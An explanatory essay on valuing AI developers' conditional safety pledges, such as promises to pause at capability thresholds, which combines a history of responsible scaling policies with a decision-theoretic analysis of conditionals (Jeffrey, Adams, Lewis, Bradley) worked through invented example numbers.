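# How to value conditional AI safety pledges, such as a promise to pause at a capability threshold

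## What a conditional safety pledge contains

A conditional safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer to take a protective step if one of its models turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. The step may be a better defence against theft or misuse or, if that defence isn't ready, a pause in training the model or offering it to customers. These pledges are also called if-then commitments. Since 2023, about a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have published safety policies that include pledges of this kind. They are hard to value because outsiders have to judge them before anyone knows whether the condition will ever be met.

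Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If an AI model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help from it. If the safeguards needed more time, the developer would have to delay release or further development.

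### The parts of the promise

The *trigger* is the condition that puts the promised action into force. Karnofsky's trigger is a *capability threshold*, which depends on what the model can do, whatever its size or price. He defines it more precisely than most company documents do. His malicious novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model reaches the threshold when its advice would give such a person a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon, and he suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent. A *crossing* occurs when a model reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone notices. A *declaration* is the official finding, by the developer or an outside assessor, that a crossing has occurred.

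The developer promises safeguards first, with a pause as the fallback. It may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract the advice, and may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work, which a thief could run elsewhere) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't manage these safeguards should not deploy the model or even keep it, and Karnofsky thinks this probably means halting further development once there are warning signs. A developer could therefore cross the threshold without pausing and still keep its promise, provided the safeguards were ready in time.

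Companies differ in what they would halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies. METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the policies have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development, but only six have both, and Cohere's has neither. Even this count is somewhat generous, because it includes NVIDIA, whose policy mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary" but doesn't say when that would be in the passage METR cites.

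The *release condition* determines when a pause may end. Karnofsky's developer may resume once it can put the safeguards in place. Real policies are sometimes looser. Microsoft would pause until mitigation practices have caught up with the risk. Meta would stop until it has "identified" adequate mitigations, and OpenAI would halt at its highest risk level until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the standard. A developer could identify a safeguard many months before having it in place, though OpenAI separately requires safeguards during development at that level.

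Karnofsky also allows for an *escape clause*, which frees the developer from the pledge in stated circumstances, typically when a rival that has made no pledge is close to building a more capable model.

His example leaves open who judges whether a novice's chances have become "substantial". At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer could approve substitute measures when the required safeguards were late. At other companies it is often hard to tell who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same number of company policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and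 nuclear power. They found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, wording that a company can honour without pausing.

The last part is the *rule for amendment*. All twelve policies in METR's comparison have provisions for updating them. This is reasonable in a young field, but it lets the developer rewrite the promise before the trigger is tested. How much this should worry an outsider depends on the amendment procedure. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker between versions, and they point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot tell an honest correction from a retreat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes such a log, which lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them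 from 2026. Anyone who values a pledge over a two-year horizon is therefore valuing a text that the developer may well replace in that time.

### Where the form came from

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), speaking as METR's policy director, dates the first formulation of conditional safety pledges to early 2023 and credits METR, with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano and others. The founding text is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the group published that September under its earlier name, ARC Evals. A responsible scaling policy, as METR defined it, sets out what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

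METR asked for five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These cover most of the parts described above. The limits are the triggers, the protections are the safeguards, and the response is the pause. Evaluation is the testing used to declare that a trigger has been crossed. Accountability includes a requirement that the policy not be changed in a rushed or opaque way. METR also suggested an escape clause in case rivals are reckless. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause, because the science needed for adequate protection could take a long and unpredictable time.

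Anthropic adopted the first policy of this type on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the most notable part of the policy is its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to scale outruns its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an early commentary, offered "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an acceptable alternative name for such policies, which would have been clearer.

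Conditional pledges spread through a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments obtained voluntary promises from sixteen companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that these included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation would suffice. They were largely promising to write more detailed pledges. Four more companies joined later, and METR had counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper also dates from 2024, when only the three early adopters had published anything detailed. He wrote it as a primer for people outside the companies, and he hoped that regulators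 would eventually turn the voluntary pledges into law.

### Why promise to stop later?

The main reason for a developer to promise a conditional pause rather than pause today is that people who disagree about the danger can all support the promise. METR designed these policies to appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. If the tests are accurate enough, development halts only where dangerous capabilities appear. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper calls this an appealing compromise because the worried expect important safeguards soon, while the sceptics expect little beyond some testing. Painter says that if the sceptics are right that dangerous capabilities are far away or bogus, the policy never requires an intervention and they have nothing to be upset about.

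The developer doesn't have to pause until a model crosses the threshold, but it does have to pay for tests before then and, if it means to keep its word, start building safeguards well ahead. Supporters see this preparation as a large part of the pledge's purpose. Painter says he has seen such policies bring security teams hiring and attention they would not otherwise have got, because missing safeguards might one day delay the next model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky describes the original aim as creating "forcing functions" of this sort, and he thinks they can work without ironclad commitments as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

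Conditional pledges do not suit every safeguard. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that if a safeguard is quick and cheap, the developer can install it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. A conditional pledge is worth its complexity when the safeguard is costly, needs years of preparation, or doesn't exist yet.

Agreement on conditional pauses has limits. METR revised its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to recommend conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. METR did not mean that, and its own staff held varying views on pausing. Karnofsky concedes that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough, since no test will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. People who disagree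 about the risks also have to accept the same threshold and trust the same tests, which is much harder than agreeing on the wording of a pledge.

A more modest argument for conditional pledges is that companies are more likely to agree to pause if a condition is met than to pause today. That seems right, but it gives no reason to think that waiting is safer. People can also misunderstand what a company has pledged. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants disputed whether the phrase about delaying "if needed" had ever meant that a company would stop alone while its rivals continued.

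### What is not a pledge

Several other kinds of statement have the same "if A, then B" form as a pledge or appear in the same documents, and people who confuse them with pledges misjudge their value.

A company that promises to pause if a capability threshold is crossed gives itself a new reason to pause. If it carries on regardless, it breaks its word, and people who relied on the promise have a complaint. An analyst's prediction that the company will pause gives it no such reason, and if the company carries on, the analyst was wrong. Both the promise and the prediction concern how likely a pause is once the threshold has been crossed.

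A threat gives the speaker a reason too, but it works by announcing something the listener wants to avoid. "If you release your model, we will release ours" is a threat when the speaker hopes to deter the first release. A safety pledge promises an action that the audience wants and that the developer will probably find burdensome at the time. The audience therefore worries that the developer will not follow through, whereas the target of a threat would welcome that.

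Statements of intent are hard to tell apart from pledges because companies put both in one document. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 is unusually open about the difference. It separates plans that the company expects to achieve whatever others do from a roadmap of public goals, which are explicitly "not hard commitments" and on which Anthropic will grade itself. It also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally, and a separate set of commitments that apply when competitors do the same. A recommendation that the whole industry act together as a last resort may be sincere and still leave the company free to carry on when it reaches the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Some of the old requirements survive as industry-wide recommendations, so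 readers who remember the 2023 pledge could easily miss the change.

### Crossing, pause and some invented numbers

Valuing a pledge takes three ideas from elementary probability. Let A stand for a crossing and B for a pause.

A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is, where 0 means impossible and 1 means certain. Write P(A) for the probability of a crossing. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. P(B | A), "the probability of B given A", is the chance of a pause if there has been a crossing. To find it, one sets aside every possibility in which A is false and asks in what share of the remainder B is true:

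P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

This is why the two camps can agree on a pledge while disagreeing about the danger. They may disagree widely about P(A) but still agree about P(B | A), and about how much better a pause would be than no pause if A came true.

An *expected value* is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that has a 0.1 chance of paying $50 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $5, although it never pays $5.

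This example covers one developer, one threshold and a period of two years. Its figures are invented and are not estimates for any real company. The probability of a crossing within the two years is 0.3. If the developer has made no pledge, the probability that it pauses after a crossing is 0.2. This is the *baseline*. It isn't zero because a developer might pause out of conscience or fear of lawsuits.

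The values are in arbitrary units and measure how things go for the world, not for the developer's shareholders. Two years without a crossing count as 0. A crossing followed by a pause counts as −10, because the pause delays useful products and a dangerous model still exists. A crossing with no pause counts as −65, which is an average over all such crossings, most of which might end without a catastrophe.

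For simplicity, suppose the safeguards are not ready when a model crosses the capability threshold, so a pledge would require a pause. The example also leaves out mistaken pauses, where the developer stops although no model has crossed the threshold.

If the two years could go in a thousand equally likely ways, no model would cross the threshold in 700 of them. In the other 300 one would, and without a pledge the developer would pause in a fifth of those (60) and carry on in 240.

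| Outcome with no pledge | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, then a pause | 0.06 | −10 | −0.6 |
| Crossing, no pause | 0.24 | −65 | −15.6 |
| Expected value | | | −16.2 |

The 0.06 is the chance that a crossing and a pause both happen, and it is small mainly because crossings are unlikely. The 0.2 is the chance of a pause given a crossing, and it would stay the same if crossings became ten times rarer and nothing else about the developer changed. Within the 300 histories that contain a crossing, the expected value is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−65) = −54.

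*Adherence* is the probability that a developer who has made a pledge will pause if the threshold is crossed. The example deliberately leaves its value open. Adherence would be 0.2, the same as the baseline, if the pledge changed nothing, and 1 if the developer were certain to keep its word.

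## How desirable is "if the threshold is crossed, the developer will pause"?

Without a pledge, the two years in the example have an expected value of −16.2. Suppose an outsider learns for certain that if a model crosses the threshold, the developer will pause. How much this raises the expected value depends on what "if" means. It rises to about −0.8 under the meaning used in logic textbooks, but only to −3, a gain of 13.2, under the meaning most people have in mind when they read a company's pledge. The two results differ by only about 2.2 here, but the textbook reading can make a useless or even harmful pledge look valuable.

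### What a piece of news is worth

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a way to measure this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The *desirability* of a proposition, written V, is the expected value of the world on learning that the proposition is true. V is usually interpreted as how much someone would welcome that news, an interpretation that *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) traces to a suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage.

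Jeffrey's main rule covers news of the form "X or Y", where X and Y cannot both be true:

V(X or Y) = P(X | X or Y) × V(X) + P(Y | X or Y) × V(Y)

Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, call it the Jeffrey-Bolker mixing law. The news that one of two things has happened is worth the average of what news of each would be worth, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them has happened. The example's figure of −54 for a crossing, now written V(A), is such an average.

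Jeffrey sets the zero of his scale at the status quo, because something already certain isn't news. In the example, zero is two years without a crossing, so the status quo is at −16.2. Moving the zero doesn't change which of two propositions is more desirable, or by how much, but it does cause some confusion later.

### The logician's "if"

In elementary logic, "if A, B" means "not A, or B". This *material conditional* is false only when A is true and B is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* notes that this conditional is simple and seems to serve well enough for mathematical proofs, but that Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, already granted that it misses some ordinary uses of "if".

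Applied to the pledge, the material conditional is true in every history except those where a model crosses the threshold and the developer carries on. There were 240 of those in the thousand. An outsider who learns that the conditional is true strikes them out and keeps 760: the 700 without a crossing and the 60 with a crossing and a pause. Jeffrey's rule then gives

V(not A, or B) = (700/760) × 0 + (60/760) × (−10) ≈ −0.8

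That is a gain of about 15.4 over the status quo, but much of it comes from crossings becoming less likely rather than from pausing. Most crossings in the example end without a pause, so an outsider who rules those out rules out most crossings. Crossings made up 300 of the original 1,000 histories and now make up 60 of the remaining 760, so the probability of a crossing has dropped from 0.3 to about 0.08.

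If a pause did no good at all, every crossing would count as −54, whether or not the developer paused. The status quo would still be 0.3 × (−54) = −16.2. On learning the material conditional, the outsider again keeps 760 histories, of which 60 now count as −54, so the average is about −4.3. The news that the developer will make a useless pause therefore appears to be worth 11.9.

The problem is worse if pausing is harmful, perhaps because it hands the lead to a more reckless rival. Suppose a crossing with a pause is worth −70 and a crossing without one is worth −50. These figures also average −54 at the baseline, so the value of the status quo is unchanged. The material conditional is now worth about −5.5. An outsider who values the pledge this way will still rate it nearly 11 units above the status quo, although everyone would be better off if the developer broke it.

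The same mistake distorts comparisons between plans. If a pause would be harmful, the sensible plan is to carry on after a crossing. Read as a material conditional, "if there is a crossing, the developer carries on" excludes only the 60 histories with a pause and has a value of about −12.8. The outsider therefore prefers the pausing plan, at −5.5. Once a model crosses the threshold, carrying on is better by 20 units and the outsider's preference reverses, even though the plan already provided for a crossing. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. Huttegger and Rothfus cite a 2020 proof by Rothfus that people who maximise desirability can be dynamically inconsistent if they treat their plans as material conditionals. One "or" statement can be better news than another, even when each of its halves is worse than the matching half of the other, because it raises the probability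 of its better half more.

A company can also make the material conditional nearly certain, without becoming any more willing to pause, by falling so far behind that it is very unlikely to cross the threshold. If P(A) were 0.01 and the chance of a pause after a crossing were still 0.2, the material conditional would have a probability of 0.992, but that would not justify near-certain trust that the company would pause after a crossing.

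### Adams' thesis

People seem to judge "if" statements differently. They suppose that the first part is true and then ask how likely the second part is. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test, after Frank Ramsey. For an *indicative conditional*, which concerns what will in fact happen if A in fact turns out true, the answer is the conditional probability of B given A. This is *Adams' thesis*, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams:

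P(if A, B) = P(B | A)

Jeffrey had already proposed it in 1964. Bradley says in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals* that both introspection and psychologists' experiments on hypothetical reasoning strongly support it. In the example, the thesis gives "if a model crosses the threshold, the developer will pause" a probability of 0.2 before any pledge, while the material conditional has a probability of 0.76. An outsider who took 0.76 as a measure of confidence in the developer would mostly be counting the probability that no model crosses the threshold.

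Defenders of the material conditional answer that "if I try to climb Mt. Everest, I will succeed" is very probably true when said by someone who will never try, and sounds wrong only because saying it breaks other rules of conversation. Bradley objects that "it is *probable* that if I try to climb Mt. Everest, I will succeed" sounds just as wrong, even though on the material reading it correctly reports a high probability. The simpler explanation, given by Adams' thesis, is that the conditional's probability is low. This objection seems decisive for pledges at least, since the outsider wants to know how probable the conditional is and has little interest in whether it is proper to assert.

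### Lewis's proof

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis showed that Adams' thesis leads to absurd results if conditionals are ordinary statements, true in some possible histories and false in the rest. The example has all the numbers needed to follow the proof.

Assume that "if A, B" is an ordinary statement and that Adams' thesis holds for the outsider both now and after learning something new.

1. Suppose the outsider learns that there is a pause. Only the 60 histories with a crossing and a pause remain. In these, a pause is certain given a crossing, so by Adams' thesis the conditional has probability 1.
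2. Suppose instead that the outsider learns that there is no pause. Then 940 histories remain. A pause now has probability 0 given a crossing, so the conditional has probability 0.
3. Before learning either thing, the outsider's probability for any ordinary statement must be the average of what it would become, weighted by the chance of each discovery. That is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0 = 0.06.
4. But Adams' thesis put the probability of the conditional at 0.2.

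Whatever numbers we use, steps 1 to 3 make the probability of "if A, B" equal to P(B), the overall probability of a pause. Combined with the thesis, they imply that P(B | A) = P(B), so a crossing could never make a pause more or less likely, and by the same reasoning rain could never make wet streets more likely. Philosophers call this a *triviality result*, because the thesis could then hold only for someone with trivial beliefs.

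The 700 quiet histories cause the problem. None of them contains a pause, so they all remain in step 2. If the conditional is true in even one of them, learning that there is no pause can't reduce its probability to 0. If it is false in all of them, then "if there is a crossing, the developer will pause" can be true only when a pause happens, and every developer that never faces a crossing counts as one that would have carried on. Bradley builds his own triviality argument from this dilemma. It needs only a weak consequence of Adams' thesis, namely that someone who is certain that B is false, and who thinks A is possible, should be certain that "if A, B" is false.

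Philosophers disagree about how to respond to Lewis's result. Lewis gave up Adams' thesis as a claim about belief. Dorothy Edgington and Allan Gibbard kept the thesis and concluded that conditionals don't state facts. On their view, saying "if A, B" only expresses confidence in B on the supposition of A. Others think the result doesn't force this choice. Hugh Mellor, in *How to Believe a Conditional* (1993), denies that it deprives conditionals of truth conditions. The debate continues, and Willer (2024), in *Credences for strict conditionals*, calls it a "notorious problem" to make sense of the probabilities that people give to conditionals.

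Denying that conditionals are true or false makes it harder to explain how people reason with them. People argue about whether a company would pause much as they argue about facts, and they draw factual conclusions from the answer. From "if a model crosses the threshold, they will pause" and "a model has crossed it", people infer that the company will pause. Bradley asks how this inference could work if the conditional makes no claim about the world.

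### Two entries for each history

Bradley's own solution is to change what makes a conditional true. A full description of a possibility needs one entry for what actually happens and another for what happens on the supposition that A is true. If A is in fact true, the two entries must agree, a condition Bradley calls *Centring*. For example, if a model does cross the threshold and the developer pauses, then the supposed crossing also ends in a pause. If A is false, what actually happens doesn't determine the second entry.

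Sorted like this, the thousand histories look as follows.

| What actually happens | Supposing a crossing, the developer pauses | Supposing a crossing, it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, then a pause | 60 | 0 |
| Crossing, no pause | 0 | 240 |
| No crossing | 140 | 560 |

The conditional is true throughout the middle column, which holds 200 histories, so its probability is 0.2. That agrees with Adams' thesis.

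The agreement depends on the bottom row's 700 histories splitting one to four, the same ratio as the histories with a crossing. This is what Bradley calls *Restricted Independence*, the assumption that whether the conditional is true is independent of whether A is true. For the pledge, it means that a developer that would pause is as likely to reach the threshold as one that wouldn't. Bradley defends the assumption for indicative conditionals by appealing to what supposing is. When someone supposes that A is in fact true, their verdict on B shouldn't depend on how likely A was.

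Bradley chose this assumption over a stronger one. Jeffrey and Robert Stalnaker had proposed that the conditional takes the value P(B | A) in every history where A is false, so each quiet history would count as one-fifth true. Bradley tests the idea with an untossed coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. If it has two tails, "if someone tosses it, it will land heads" has no chance of being true, and it would be wrong to call it half true just because nobody knows which coin it is. Similarly, the 140 histories may all have a chief executive who would stand by the pledge, and the 560 may all have one who wouldn't. Restricted Independence allows this because it requires only that the quiet histories average 0.2.

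Step 2 of Lewis's proof requires the conditional to have probability 0 once the outsider learns that there is no pause. But if the outsider simply strikes out the 60 histories with a pause, 140 of the remaining 940 still make the conditional true, so its probability is about 0.15. To keep satisfying Adams' thesis, the outsider must also revise the bottom row by moving those 140 histories into the right-hand column. Bradley's response therefore keeps the meaning of the sentence fixed but restricts which beliefs about facts and suppositions can go together. The drawback is that simply striking out possibilities is no longer always the right way to learn. How serious this is depends on how much one wants to keep both Adams' thesis and the view that conditionals can be true.

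Alan Hájek, another philosopher, thinks the theory assumes too much for a different reason. He doubts that for every "if" there is a fact about what would have followed. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that the theory should be judged by how well it explains the way people use conditionals, and that such a fact may exist even if it is hard to find out. The valuation doesn't depend on who is right. Someone who thinks there is no truth about what a developer would have done in a quiet history can treat the split of the bottom row as bookkeeping and will arrive at the same figure.

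### The value of the indicative conditional

If we learn that the indicative conditional is true, we keep only the middle column of the table. That column has 60 histories valued at −10 and 140 valued at 0, so the average value is −600/200 = −3. A crossing occurs in 60 of these 200 histories, so the news changes what follows a crossing but leaves its probability at 0.3.

The general formula comes from Jeffrey's rule. The indicative conditional can be true in two ways that exclude each other: there is a crossing and a pause, or there is no crossing and the developer would have paused. If learning the conditional leaves P(A) alone, these have weights P(A) and P(not A). If, in addition, the quiet histories are worth the same whether or not the developer would have paused, then

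V(if A, B) = P(not A) × V(not A) + P(A) × V(A and B)

which is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = −3. The status quo has the same form, with V(A) in place of V(A and B). Subtracting one from the other removes the quiet histories altogether:

gain = P(A) × [V(A and B) − V(A)] = 0.3 × [−10 − (−54)] = 13.2

The gain now depends only on the chance of a crossing and the improvement that a pause would bring. The useless pause from the earlier test now has a gain of 0. The harmful one has a gain of 0.3 × [−70 − (−54)] = −4.8, so the outsider correctly regards it as bad news.

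*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) uses the same formula. One of its axioms sets the desirability of a conditional equal to the desirability of its second part given its first, multiplied by the probability of the first. One of the proofs also uses the longer version, with a term for the case where A is false. Bradley follows Jeffrey in setting the status quo at zero, which adds 16.2 to every value in the example. A quiet two years is then worth 16.2 and a crossing with a pause 6.2, so the conditional is worth 0.7 × 16.2 + 0.3 × 6.2 = 13.2.

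That paper derives the formula from axioms about belief and desire, without using pairs of histories. In it, Bradley also explained the triviality results differently, blaming the assumption that conditionals obey the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The formula therefore doesn't seem to depend on any one theory of what conditionals mean. The earlier *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (Bradley, 1998) shows that a rational person's preferences among conditional sentences determine a set of probabilities that fits Adams' thesis, along with desirabilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

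The formula also removes the inconsistency in planning. Huttegger and Rothfus prove that someone who maximises desirability will stick to a plan chosen at the outset if the conditionals in the plan have two properties that Bradley gives to indicatives. The first is that "if A, B" is at least as desirable as "if A, C" exactly when "A and B" is at least as desirable as "A and C". For the pledge, this means that pausing is the better promise exactly when it is the better thing to do after the threshold is crossed. The second, *Additivity*, lets one value each clause of a plan separately and add the results, provided that exactly one of the clauses' conditions will come true.

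The proviso on Additivity matters for real policies, which often have separate thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A single model may cross both. If each pledge alone had a gain of 13.2, but every model that crossed one threshold also crossed the other at the same moment, one pause would deal with both. The two pledges together would then be worth 13.2, not 26.4. To add correctly, one first has to split the possibilities into those where only the first threshold is crossed, only the second, both, or neither.

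The 13.2 is also the value of being certain that the developer would pause if the threshold were crossed. A pledge that raises adherence only part of the way from 0.2 to 1 provides the same fraction of the gain.

### Other ways a conditional can be good or bad news

The derivation needed two assumptions, and both can fail. Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, proposes a general measure of how desirable a conditional is and uses it to explore the different ways in which conditionals can bring good or bad news. In Jeffrey's framework, the desirability of a conditional must satisfy the following equation whether or not the assumptions hold:

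V(if A, B) = P(A | if A, B) × V(A and B) + P(not A | if A, B) × V(not A, and if A, B)

This equation applies Jeffrey's rule again, without assuming that learning the conditional leaves the weights or the quiet histories unchanged. This form makes it easier to see which terms can make the conditional good or bad news.

A conditional "if A, then B" may be good news because B would improve matters if A came true. The 13.2 comes from this benefit, which is what people usually have in mind when they welcome a pledge.

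It may also change how likely A is. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient, "If the biopsy is positive, we will operate on Monday." The patient would want prompt surgery after a positive result, but the remark may still be alarming, because surgeons don't usually reserve an operating theatre for a result they don't expect. A pledge changes the probability of A when developers that would pause are more or less likely to reach the threshold than those that wouldn't, and Restricted Independence then fails.

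The remaining possibility is that the conditional affects the value of the histories in which A is false, even though the pause never happens in them. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, give examples of people who care about what could have been. In one, two patients with equal claims need the only available kidney, and the one who doesn't get it dies. Most people think this is less bad if the hospital held a fair lottery, because the patient who died at least had a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson call the opposite view, that only what actually happens matters, *ethical actualism*. The economist Paul Samuelson relied on a similar idea to defend orthodox decision theory, and the philosopher John Broome has cited his argument with approval. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't require ethical actualism.

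It isn't absurd to prefer living alongside a company that would stop if its product became dangerous, even if the danger never arrives. People similarly object to having a master, even a lenient one. If they count each quiet history as one unit better when the developer would have paused, the value of the conditional rises from −3 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. The value of the status quo also rises by 0.14, because the developer would already have paused in 140 of the quiet histories, so the gain over the status quo is 13.76. The effect is small with these figures, but it would grow as crossings became rarer, and for a very remote threshold it could account for most of the pledge's value.

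The quiet histories can also change value because a developer that would pause may have other good habits, such as guarding its models carefully, that do some good whether or not the threshold is crossed. An outsider who learns the conditional therefore learns something about these habits too. The figure of 13.2 leaves this out.

Stefánsson then argues that the desirability of a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different, cannot be reduced to the desirability of plain facts.

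### Is a crossing still bad once you have assumed it?

The gain of 13.2 contains the difference V(A and B) − V(A), which Bradley takes to be the right measure of how desirable B is on the supposition that A is true. For a pause given a crossing, this difference is −10 − (−54) = 44. Bradley models the measure on conditional probability. The probability of getting wet given rain doesn't reflect how likely rain is, and he thinks the desirability of getting wet given rain likewise shouldn't reflect how good or bad the rain is.

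Awkwardly, this means that if we suppose a model has crossed the threshold, the desirability of its doing so is V(A) − V(A) = 0. Once people assume that the crossing has happened, they can no longer want or fear it.

The decision theorist James Joyce thinks this is wrong, because one can suppose that a disaster will happen and still find it dreadful. He prefers an absolute measure, on which the desirability of B supposing A is the desirability of the situation in which both are true. By his measure, a crossing still counts as −54 after one has supposed it, and a pause after a crossing counts as −10. He also thinks that choosing requires comparisons across different suppositions. In his example, someone has to choose between birding and surfing without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks this person has to compare how good it would be for the friend to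 bring binoculars if they go birding with how good it would be if they go surfing.

Bradley accepts that Joyce's measure makes sense and is interesting, but he finds it odd that Joyce uses an absolute measure for desirability while keeping a relative one for probability. He also denies that the choice needs the comparison Joyce describes, because the person can compare the two outings as a whole, with their possible equipment, from their present standpoint.

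Philosophers also disagree about whether learning a proposition should change its desirability. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that the assumption that it doesn't, called *Invariance*, contradicts Jeffrey's own theory, because as a proposition becomes certain, its desirability must approach that of the status quo, which Jeffrey fixes at zero. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that the dispute isn't substantive. After learning something, one can keep the old zero or move it to the new status quo, and the choice is like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each option fits some intuitions. If two independent goods are worth $5 each, a person who supposes that they already have one should pay $5 for the other, not $10, which fits Bradley's measure. But how happy they would be to have both depends on the combined value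 of $10, which fits Joyce's.

Schwarz seems to be right about the arithmetic. With Bradley's measure, the outsider multiplies 44 by the 0.3 chance of a crossing and gets 13.2. With Joyce's, the outsider averages −10 and 0, weighted by probability, to get −3, then subtracts the status quo value of −16.2, which also gives 13.2. The result is wrong only if someone mixes the two measures, for instance by treating 0.3 × (−10) = −3 as the pledge's *contribution*, which would make a helpful pledge look harmful.

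Still, Joyce's objection points to a mistake that people could easily make with a pledge, because a pledge can have a high value simply because the situation without it is terrible. Suppose another developer has a milder threshold, where a crossing counts as −2 with a pause and −12 without one, and the other figures are as before. V(A) is then −10, and certainty of a pause is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The pledge on the severe threshold has more than five times that value. Yet if both pledges were certain to hold, the expected value would be −3 with the severe threshold and −0.6 with the milder one. A regulator deciding where a pledge would do the most good should look at the gain, but one deciding whether to let a developer go anywhere near the threshold needs Joyce's absolute figures, which show how bad things would be even if the developer kept its word.

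### Bets and promises

The difference between the two readings of "if" is easiest to see in betting. A ticket that pays $1 if "not A, or B" is true pays out if the developer pauses, but also if no model crosses the threshold. A *conditional bet* on B given A pays $1 if a model crosses the threshold and the developer pauses, and nothing if a model crosses it and the developer doesn't pause. If no model crosses the threshold, the bookmaker cancels the bet and returns the stake.

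| Outcome | Histories in 1,000 | Bet on the material conditional | Conditional bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, then a pause | 60 | Pays $1 | Pays $1 |
| Crossing, no pause | 240 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| No crossing | 700 | Pays $1 | Returns the stake |

A fair price for the bet on the material conditional is 76 cents, since it pays in 760 of the thousand histories. A fair price for the conditional bet is 20 cents. The buyer has a 0.06 chance of receiving $1 and a 0.7 chance of getting the 20 cents back, so the expected payout is $0.06 + $0.14 = $0.20. This price equals P(B | A), as expected from Adams' thesis. If crossings became much rarer, the price of the material conditional bet would rise towards a dollar, while the price of the conditional bet would stay at 20 cents.

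Conditional bets suggest another theory of conditionals, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. "If A, then B" is true if A and B are both true, false if A is true and B is false, and neither if A is false. Its probability is the chance that it is true given that it is either true or false, which again yields Adams' thesis. Bradley once held such a view but gave it up because he thought nobody had convincingly explained how these conditionals combine into longer sentences. Mura (2021), in *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results*, tries to do so using a modified version of de Finetti's theory that agrees with Adams' logic and escapes Lewis's result.

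Whichever theory of conditional statements is right, a conditional promise works much like a conditional bet. If no model crosses the threshold, the developer has neither kept nor broken its promise to pause. If Bradley is right, there may still be a truth about what the developer would have done, but the developer can keep its promise only by pausing after a model crosses the threshold.

So if the threshold has never been crossed, a developer's clean record is little evidence that it would pause. Suppose twelve companies have each gone two years without a crossing. Their pledges are all true as material conditionals, because a material conditional is true whenever its condition is not met, and anyone who bet on those has won every time. Conditional bets on the same pledges would have been called off and the stakes returned. In the example, an outsider who knows that the two years passed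 without a crossing should use the bottom row of the earlier table. The developer would have paused in 140 of those 700 histories, so the probability that it is the pausing sort is still 0.2.

The pledge has value even if the threshold is never crossed, just as fire insurance has value in a year without a fire. The 13.2 is an average over all the histories, including the 700 in which the threshold is never crossed. A developer can also break other parts of its policy without crossing the threshold. For example, if it promised to test its models every six months and skipped the tests, outsiders learn something about how it treats its promises.

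## What a pledge reveals and what it changes

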